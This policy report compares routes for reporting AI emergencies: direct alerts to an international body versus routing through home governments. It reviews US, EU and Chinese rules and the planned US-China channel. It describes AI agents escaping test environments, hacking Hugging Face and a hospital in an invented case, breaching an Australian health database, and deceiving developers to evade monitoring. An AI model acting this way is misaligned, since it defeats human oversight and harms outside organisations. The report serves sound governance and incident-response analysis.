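# Should AI companies report emergencies directly to an international body or through their home governments?

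## The two routes and the choices between them

AI companies sometimes learn that one of their systems is causing harm, or is about to, in other countries. A quick warning to those countries can limit the damage. The company could send the warning directly to an international organisation, or it could tell its home government and let it decide who else should know. Governments have had rules for decades on such warnings about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. Which route AI companies should use is still an open question, partly because there is not yet an international organisation to receive their warnings.

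In a hypothetical case, a company in country A is a *frontier developer*, meaning it trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. One Saturday night, its engineers discover that a group of its AI agents (programs that use other software to carry out long tasks on their own) is breaking into the computers of a hospital group in country B and a port operator in country C. The agents run on machines that the developer rents from a *cloud provider* in country D. The engineers do not know how the agents got loose, how many other systems they have reached, or whether shutting down the rented machines would stop them.

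Country A is the developer's *home state*, the country with main legal authority over the company. B and C are *affected states*, where the incident causes or threatens harm. The cloud provider's home state is D. The developer can read its agents' logs, the cloud provider can cut off the machines, and the hospital sees only logins it cannot explain. No single government has authority over all of them. An *alerting body* would be an international organisation that receives, checks and passes on warnings about such incidents.

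The case is invented, but it closely resembles real incidents. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported four cases that summer in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

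### Three ways to send a warning, and four powers

Under *direct reporting*, the developer sends its alert straight to the alerting body. It may also tell its government, but the government cannot veto the alert. Under *home-state routing*, the developer reports only to its own government, which decides whether to inform the alerting body. The government would normally do so through its *national contact point*, the office that sends and receives the state's official alerts. Under *parallel notification*, the developer sends the same alert to its government and the alerting body at the same time. Any arrangement that informs the alerting body early could also give the government a *hold*, a limited right to delay the body from passing the alert on, for instance while officials check that the text does not reveal an unpatched software flaw.

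These labels settle less than they seem to, because the debate often merges four separate powers.

Sending the alert is the easiest step to grant. Nothing physical prevents the developer in country A from emailing the United Nations, but it has no assurance of receipt, which requires somebody on duty to open the message, log it and treat it as official business. *Verification*, checking whether the alert is true and complete enough to act on, is harder. The alerting body would want the agents' logs from the developer and perhaps traffic records from the cloud provider, and the governments of countries A and D could each object to handing those over. After receiving and verifying the alert, the body may still need country A's consent before passing anything on to countries B and C.

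So a treaty could nominally provide for direct reporting and still leave the home state with an effective veto at the last step. Conversely, if the law required the home government to forward every alert unedited within an hour, the government would have almost nothing to decide, and home-state routing would work much like direct reporting with a short delay. A proposal that specifies only who sends the alert therefore leaves most of the question unanswered.

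### Alerts, reports and information sharing

An *alert* is an urgent first warning of a serious incident, sent before the facts are complete so that others can act. It is easy to confuse with the paperwork that comes later. The most careful vocabulary for these activities comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates the activities in its title as follows.

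- Information sharing is continuous and runs in many directions. Companies, researchers and governments exchange findings ahead of trouble, usually by choice, and the exchange depends on trust.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. It runs one way, within a defined time window, and usually because the law requires it.
- Incident response is the real-time work of containing the incident and recovering from it. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams mostly lead it.

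The Forum has no separate category for an urgent alert. An alert has the timing of incident response but the direction of incident reporting, so a system designed for only one of them will probably handle alerts badly. The Forum warns that deadlines that require a finished root-cause analysis lead to premature and unreliable reports, which is a good reason to keep alerts and reports separate. A first alert does not need this analysis. For the hospital in country B, it would be enough to learn what the agents' traffic looks like, which systems they target and whom to call. The explanation can follow in a report days or weeks later.

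The Forum's information-sharing agreement would not fill the gap either. Since March 2025, members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If the developer in country A belonged to the Forum, it could use the agreement to warn its competitors, who might find the same weakness in their own agents. The Forum reports that the agreement has already led to security improvements at member firms. But the pilot covers only member companies, which leaves out the hospital and the port, and the Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments.

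### What exists in late 2026

No international organisation is known to have the job of taking the developer's call, the authority to ask for its logs, and an agreed procedure for warning countries B and C. The existing international bodies are mostly forums for discussion.

The United Nations has two new AI institutions: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where policy is debated. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report shortly before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to a United Nations briefing. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes the Dialogue as two days of discussion among governments, companies, academics and civil society. Neither institution has an office for handling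 emergencies, but some narrower arrangements exist or are planned. The European Union's AI Office takes reports from developers under EU law, and the United States and China plan a channel between themselves for AI incidents.

The gap was clearest at the UN Security Council's meeting on frontier AI on 23 September 2026, where several speakers asked for it to be filled. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, with secure channels linking governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging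 Face, the company that the agents had attacked in July, went furthest on what should be shared. He suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. In Xinhua's account, none of the four settled whether companies or governments would do the notifying.

Two of those requests came from the heads of companies that would have to send the alerts. Corporate reluctance is a real problem, but companies' stated positions are not what blocks an alerting body. Government opposition is a more obvious obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took nearly the opposite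 position, saying that the United Kingdom would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year and called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His request was to governments and did not specify who would report what to whom.

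Even with a mandate, a new body would have little to build on. In December 2025, the think tank The Future Society brought together 36 experts from 12 countries in London. The resulting document, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, described AI incidents as coming to light mainly through journalism, social media and litigation, and response capacity as existing "on paper only". These points had notable support among the experts but were not a consensus. The document also recommended shared multilateral incident repositories, which would help investigators spot patterns over months but would do little for a hospital that needs help immediately.

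### What the main proposals say about the route

There are several proposals for international AI bodies or crisis plans, but most contain little about how a company's warning would reach other countries.

The most explicit plan is the undated *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*. Governments would report within 48 hours of an incident, through existing secure national contact points. The triggers are low: death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure lasting more than an hour. Each government would send a model card (a standard description of the AI system) and a short summary covering the type of failure, whether the incident is contained, its impact and the planned follow-up. The plan would coordinate this through the two countries' national AI institutes and, in the future, an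 international institute for AI security.

This is a soft form of home-state routing, because the plan rests on the expectation that reporting will work best if it is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. A government could therefore choose not to report. The four powers are divided in an odd way. Governments would send and receive the reports, but a joint working group of developers from both countries would review them, so competitors of the company in trouble would do part of the checking. The plan does not explain how a government would first learn of the incident from its own company, or provide for telling anyone else. If country A were the United States and the hospital were in Kenya, the alert would go to Beijing, but the plan would not require anyone to tell Kenya.

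*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding global rules are close to impossible for now and may become feasible only after an AI disaster, so governments should draft agreements in advance and keep them ready. It finds that no existing international institution yet looks well suited to handling a global AI crisis, because they lack enforcement power, speed and technical capacity. It recommends that companies expand trusted emergency channels with their *national* governments. It also suggests that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, and that governments should have emergency powers that include activating international crisis channels.

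Together, those pieces route reports through the company's home government but don't establish how they would reach other countries. The government may pass on the warning, and a UN office may someday write a procedure for doing so. Companies have no route for reporting directly to the UN. The institute would prefer to place rapid-response teams within the international network of national AI safety institutes, beginning with allied countries that already trust one another. That seems right to both critics and supporters of global governance as a judgement about what is feasible in 2026, but an affected state outside those alliances would depend on the goodwill of others.

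OpenAI's position on international AI governance has changed several times, but the company has not clearly favoured either reporting route. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said that OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggested building it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, with its counterparts abroad. He did not say who would report incidents to whom. The nuclear comparison suggests reporting through home governments, since governments do the notifying under the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. Lehane's later essay, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), also leans that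 way, since it treats incident reporting as a duty under US state and federal law and does not mention it when discussing international measures. The forum that Altman proposed in July would set standards and analyse risks, but his proposal does not specify the route for an alert either.

Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, comes closest to describing a single global channel, though for a different purpose. The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises his op-ed in TIME. Truby imagines an AI far more capable than any human team escaping control, warns that fragmented national or corporate reactions would be dangerous, and calls for a UN-backed framework with warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a "single authorised channel for communication and containment". He is largely concerned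 with who may speak for humanity to such a system. The summary does not cover how the developer's first warning would reach the UN, and his plan could work with either route. Even a single channel for outgoing decisions would probably need many channels for incoming alarms.

None of these four proposals, then, gives a company an explicit right to alert an international body without going through its government.

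### Which incidents would need an international alert

Any route will clog if companies send everything down it. The most detailed attempt to say what belongs there comes from a research group at Arcadia Impact, an AI governance organisation. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety to build a sequence of eight criteria:

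1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude the domain, as it often does for military uses?
3. Has the AI helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or has the developer lost control? Any of these means immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
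4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them as a cluster.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containment need international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

An incident then gets one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that it needs international coordination, "alert" means that other countries should get information or support, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. These terms can be confusing because an urgent first warning, like the one the developer in country A must send, corresponds to "escalate", while the study's "alert" is the milder outcome. The group ran ten incidents through the sequence.

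| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm across several providers | Escalate |
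| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot; AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-written news | Escalate |
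| A Russian-linked network of websites seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate |

The runaway agents in the invented case would qualify immediately under the third criterion, because the developer has lost control of them. The group's reasons for this fast track fit the case well. There is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. On the group's reading, the laws now in force trigger much later, because most reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, begin only once harm has occurred. SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe include more than $1 billion in property damage, 5,000 times the figure in the US–China plan. In the first hour, with agents inside a hospital network but no patient yet hurt, the developer might not have to report anything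 unless the agents had deceived it to get around its controls.

The test used a small sample of ten incidents, relied on the same group to design and apply the criteria, and finished before the agent break-outs of summer 2026. Its results are also less reliable for diffuse harms than the table suggests. According to the study, the image and psychological-harm cases escalated on severity, yet neither reached the required fourth level in any single category of harm. The sequence did work as intended for sudden, severe events with an identifiable AI cause, which are the main reason to have an emergency channel.

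Near misses are more contentious. The Frontier Model Forum would generally leave them to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad mandatory triggers bury serious reports and discourage candour. Its view should be discounted somewhat because its members are the companies that would have to report, but its concern about burying serious reports is sound. The Forum and the Arcadia group are also closer than they appear, because the Arcadia group asks only for information sharing or support after a near miss and reserves full escalation for graver cases.

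Gomez and colleagues conclude that, for most types of incident, the early signs are visible almost entirely to developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. This is the study's most relevant finding for the choice of route, and Gomez and colleagues use it to argue for mandatory reporting. The exception is the Russian influence campaigns, which were identified by intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors. Pooling every developer's data would not have revealed the pattern, so an alerting body that heard only from companies would have missed these campaigns.

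## Reporting through the home government

Suppose country A, the developer's home state in the invented case, is the United States. Before the hospital in country B learns of the event, the company must decide that it is reportable and tell an agency. The agency must read the report and take it seriously. Another part of the government, probably one dealing with intelligence or foreign policy, must agree to release the report, and an office with foreign counterparts must then send it on. American and Chinese rules cover the first two steps in some detail but barely address the others.

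### The company decides whether the event counts

Three American states have passed incident-reporting laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 is already in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It can take four forms:

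- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws set the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

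The first three headings require actual harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report under the first heading until someone was hurt.

With no patient hurt yet, the developer's lawyers would turn to the fourth heading and have to decide whether the agents deceived the developer or just used an opening that nobody had closed. The engineers can't answer that yet because they don't know how the agents got loose. Arnold and Llerena apply the same conditions to the July attack on Hugging Face and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. They object that the laws require a company, before reporting, to establish facts that would come out only through a report and the follow-up to it. Their objection seems right, and it matters even more for an alert than for a report.

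The company is therefore the first party that can block a report, and it can do so in good faith. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said at the end of November that no breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). That fine is a weak deterrent for a company that has more than $500 million in revenue and can plausibly argue that the event never qualified.

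Arnold and Llerena would replace the definition with a broader test of whether the information would change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and failed safeguards would all count, so the test would easily cover the runaway agents. Outside a small group of severe cases, they would accept slower reports and let companies anonymise and aggregate some of them. This suits a government that wants to learn about AI over time, but a hospital can't act on an aggregated report. The hospital would benefit more from their suggestion that, where rapid reporting would get in the way of containing an incident, the law could ask for a bare notice first and the details afterwards.

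### Who receives the report, and when

If the company decides that it must report, the recipient and the deadline depend on which rule applies.

| Rule | First recipient | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| California, SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | A law enforcement or public safety agency | 24 hours | In force |
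| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A state agency | 72 hours | From 2027 |
| US securities rules, listed companies only | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after the company finds the incident material | In force |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Federal officials | Immediately | No clear legal force |
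| China's cybersecurity incident measures, ordinary private operators | Provincial cyberspace administration | 4 hours | In force |

California requires a report within 24 hours only if a critical safety incident also poses an imminent risk. Otherwise, the developer has 15 days to report the incident. New York and Illinois would require a report within 72 hours.

Arnold and Llerena also describe the existing laws as requiring little more in the first report than the date and a brief summary. That would be enough for an alert if the summary had to include what other potential victims need, such as the agents' targets and how to recognise their traffic. The state laws don't require this because their drafters expected the readers to be regulators.

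The securities rule exists to protect investors, and its four-day deadline starts when the company judges that a cybersecurity incident is material to them. An attack that devastates a foreign hospital might cost the developer too little to qualify. Yet this is the only American rule in the table that would inform people in other countries directly, because the filing is public.

### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

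No general federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella found in September 2026 that a company that discovers such behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it, unless the event also involves a data breach, harms consumers, affects investors or triggers industry-specific rules. A bill before Congress would require companies to report attempts by AI systems to evade human oversight.

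The White House moved faster than Congress, though with less legal backing. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that at its first formal meeting, a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, Hoefer adds, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity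 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents.

The voluntary practices contain a much better trigger than the state laws. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses and sets up channels for sharing information about both with the three agencies. The developer in the invented case could use these channels on Saturday night without waiting to see whether a patient gets hurt.

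Nearly two months after the task force's demand, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The "must" in the announcement is therefore more political pressure than legal obligation. That pressure could work well on a company that sells to the government or hopes to avoid tougher rules, but less well on one in a dispute with the administration.

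The definition is also hard to apply early on, because it excludes cases where an adversary's instructions are the primary cause. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in material that the agent reads. It makes sense for a later investigation to draw this distinction, but the engineers can't draw it in the first hour. Hoefer notes that the task force is looking at a broader range of incidents, including jailbreaks (users tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), so Michael's process may avoid the problem. It would help if the process accepted an alert from a company that does not yet know the cause.

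### If the developer is Chinese

China requires much faster reporting of cybersecurity incidents. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, issued national reporting measures that took effect in November 2025. The measures sort incidents into four grades and require reports on the top three. An ordinary private operator must report to its provincial cyberspace administration within four hours. If the incident is in the top two grades, the provincial office must inform the national one within another hour. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their supervising agency and the police, and central government bodies have two hours to tell their own cybersecurity offices. Companies can report through the 12387 telephone hotline, a website, WeChat, email or fax.

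The measures also let an operator that can't yet establish the cause or likely course of an incident send the basic facts first and add the rest later. The operator then has 30 days after dealing with the incident to submit a full account. On paper, Chinese law already separates an initial alert from a full report, and the national regulator could know about a major incident within five hours.

The measures are less certain to cover the runaway agents. They deal with damage to networks, information systems and data that harms the Chinese state, society or economy. A developer whose agents break into a hospital abroad while its own systems run normally might reasonably wonder whether it has had a cybersecurity incident. The 2025 National Emergency Response Plan does list AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. But *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*,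 a research preview by Karson and Koh at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes domestic AI incident reporting as underdeveloped in both countries.

Chinese law also restricts reporting directly to an international body. Under rules in force since 2021, makers of network products must report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The same rules forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the maker of the affected product. If the agents had got into the hospital through such a flaw, a Chinese developer could lawfully give details of the flaw to its own government and the foreign software company, but not to an alerting body in Geneva.

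### From the agency to another country

None of these rules requires a government to inform other countries. SB 53 comes closest to covering this. It allows California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and requires them to consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security when they do. It does not list foreign governments, so a Californian report would reach country B only if the state chose to inform the federal government and the federal government then chose to inform country B. China's measures set deadlines for provincial offices to report upwards, but none for informing anyone abroad.

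Arnold and Llerena worry about how information passes from California's government to the federal government. State agencies often lack the staff and expertise to judge a national security matter, yet some state laws restrict what they may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. Arnold and Llerena also want the United States to exchange selected incident information with close allies. The legal provision they cite for this is Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, which allows but does not require the European Commission and member states to share information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

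The United States has no published procedure for deciding whether an AI alert may leave the country. The nearest precedent is probably the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which agencies decide whether to disclose a newly found software flaw or keep it for intelligence and law enforcement use. If the agents discovered the hole in the hospital's software, the developer's alert would describe such a flaw. Officials could release the alert in full, remove the details of the flaw and send a vaguer warning, or hold everything while they argued. A hold is supposed to be limited, but officials would have no deadline, and a government with no duty to forward the alert can delay it for as long as it likes.

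It matters which officials get the alert first. NIST is a civilian standards body with little reason to withhold a warning. The NSA defends American systems but also exploits flaws in foreign ones, and Michael's office belongs to the Department of War. These two wouldn't necessarily suppress an alert about a hospital, but the federal process might send alerts first to people with a professional interest in secrecy, and the voluntary guidance doesn't specify who would overrule them.

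General international law may impose a duty that the domestic rules lack. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. A government that knows its companies' AI agents are attacking a foreign port arguably has a similar duty. No international court has applied the principle to AI, and it doesn't set a deadline or name a recipient for the warning, as states agreed to do for nuclear accidents.

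### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, during talks in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. This would cover the last step of reporting through a home government, in which that government alerts others, but only between these two countries. Bessent presented the idea as a means of communication rather than a treaty, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

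After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced an agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence"), and the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The different terms may be only branding, but if American officials came to use "SI" only for the most advanced systems, the two sides could disagree about which incidents the channel covers.

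The announcements since then have added little:

- On 3 October, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, was still describing the system as something that the United States would propose.
- On 10 November, Bessent said in a speech that Washington and Beijing had settled on a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents, as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
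- On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.
- On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

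Neither government is known to have announced that the channel is open, named an office to answer it or described a test message. As of early December 2026, the channel is best treated as an agreed plan that is not yet operating.

All three undecided points would matter on Saturday night. Without a threshold, American officials would have to decide whether a break-in at one hospital group is a national security incident, and they might reasonably say no. Without named staff, the message could go to a diplomat who doesn't understand it. And if the Chinese side has no duty to acknowledge the alert, American officials would not know whether anyone had acted on it. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche also wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

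Karson and Koh, who wrote before the September agreement, offer the most detailed suggestions for filling these gaps. They propose that the State Department run the American side of the channel with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the CAC. The two governments would also use the channel for routine exchanges, so that officials know it works before they need it. They would limit it to technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by criminals, and handle hostile acts by either state through other channels.

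Karson and Koh prefer routine use and civilian hosts because existing hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The separate defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Like these lines, an AI channel could easily fail at the moments of tension for which it exists. A civilian host would reduce the risk somewhat, although Karson and Koh accept that no channel between the two countries is immune to political shocks.

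A channel built to their design would still be voluntary and impose no enforceable commitments, which probably makes agreement easier. It would therefore have the same weaknesses as the bilateral reporting plan described earlier, because either government could stay silent without breaking a promise and neither would have to warn a third country. Bessent's description also covers only warnings between the two governments about their own models.

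### What a government can add

The strongest argument for reporting through the home government is that governments can respond to an incident in ways that neither the developer nor an alerting body can. For example, a government can order a company within its territory to preserve logs, hand over records or shut down machines if its legislature has granted it that power, while an international body would have to ask. The government can give the same orders to a cloud provider. Since the largest cloud providers and several leading developers are American, countries A and D in the invented case would often be the same country.

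The US government's authority has more gaps than this suggests. Arnold and Llerena argue that agencies will need new investigative powers to get the details that companies leave out of their reports. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when agents acted by themselves. The Justice Department could try other fraud and cybercrime laws, and the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that misled the public about safety, but these options would mostly punish a company months later and would do less to stop the agents over a weekend.

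A second advantage is that the home government has intelligence agencies. The developer can see what its agents did on its own systems, but it can't easily tell whether a foreign service was directing them or whether similar traffic is appearing elsewhere. The NSA might be able to, which would help distinguish a malfunction from an attack. It would also let the government correct a company that exaggerated, played down or misunderstood its own incident.

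A government can also speak for the state. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese port's computer systems, Beijing would want to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. An email from the developer's security team would not settle this, and Chinese officials might suspect a cover story. The US government might not convince them either, but it could at least officially deny ordering the attack and offer to help shut the agents down. For incidents between rival states, this seems a better reason to involve governments than their legal powers.

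The last argument is that companies might tell their own government more than they would tell anyone else. Hoefer observes that a good incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Domestic law can protect such a report from disclosure or limit its use in court. An alerting body could promise confidentiality, but the promise wouldn't bind American courts unless American law recognised it.

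### No duty to warn abroad

These advantages help country B only if the home government chooses to use them on B's behalf. The reporting rules do not require it to, and stricter domestic rules would not change that. If California cut its reporting deadline from 15 days to one hour, the Office of Emergency Services would learn of the emergency sooner but would still have no obligation to help the hospital.

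A government could delay passing on a company's report without bad intentions. Its officials might want to confirm the facts, protect an investigation, or avoid embarrassing themselves and a national champion. They would also deal with the effects at home first. The delay would draw little domestic criticism, because the people harmed by it would live and vote in other countries.

Australia's experience in 2026 is the clearest example so far. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, then sent its warning to a general public inbox. No American rule clearly required OpenAI to tell its home government. If it had told an American agency on the first day, no reporting rule would have required that agency to tell Australia, even though Australia is one of the United States' closest intelligence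 partners.

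## Reporting directly: American developers and the EU AI Office

The European Union requires American AI companies to report serious incidents to an authority outside the United States, which no American rule does. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers that offer their most capable models in Europe must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models. They can report to this EU-level body without permission from the US government or any of the EU's 27 member states. This is the closest working example of direct reporting, although the AI Office regulates only one region and has no mandate to warn the rest of the world. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only the EU and China had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

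### What developers must tell the AI Office

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could do damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities "as appropriate" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

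The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce it began a year later and include demanding information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

"Without undue delay" could mean an hour or a month. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) puts numbers on it. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. OpenAI signed all of it. Signatories promise to send a first report within these limits:

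| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. This is an improvement on the American state laws, which require a company to establish much more first.

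The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the available material on the model's role. The company must also explain what it has done and what it recommends that the authorities do. If it doesn't yet know something, it can say so in the report and leave the root-cause analysis for later. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that. The Frontier Model Forum's complaint about deadlines that force companies into premature analysis is therefore a weak objection to the Code.

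A first report like this would make a decent alert if it came quickly. Suppose that country B, where the runaway agents are breaking into a hospital group on Saturday night, is Germany. If the agents seriously and irreversibly disrupt the hospitals, the developer has until Monday night to report. If the event counts only as a cybersecurity breach, the deadline is Thursday night. The developer could report sooner, but neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the AI Office to warn the hospitals once it has the report. If country B were Kenya, no EU official would have to alert the Kenyan government.

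### High-risk systems and national authorities

Under the same Act, other reports go to national governments. Article 73 covers *high-risk AI systems*, which are products for sensitive uses such as medical care, hiring and policing. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that if such a system causes a serious incident, its provider must notify national market surveillance authorities. The provider reports to the authority in the member state where the incident happened, even if it is headquartered elsewhere. The Commission planned to apply this rule from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it.

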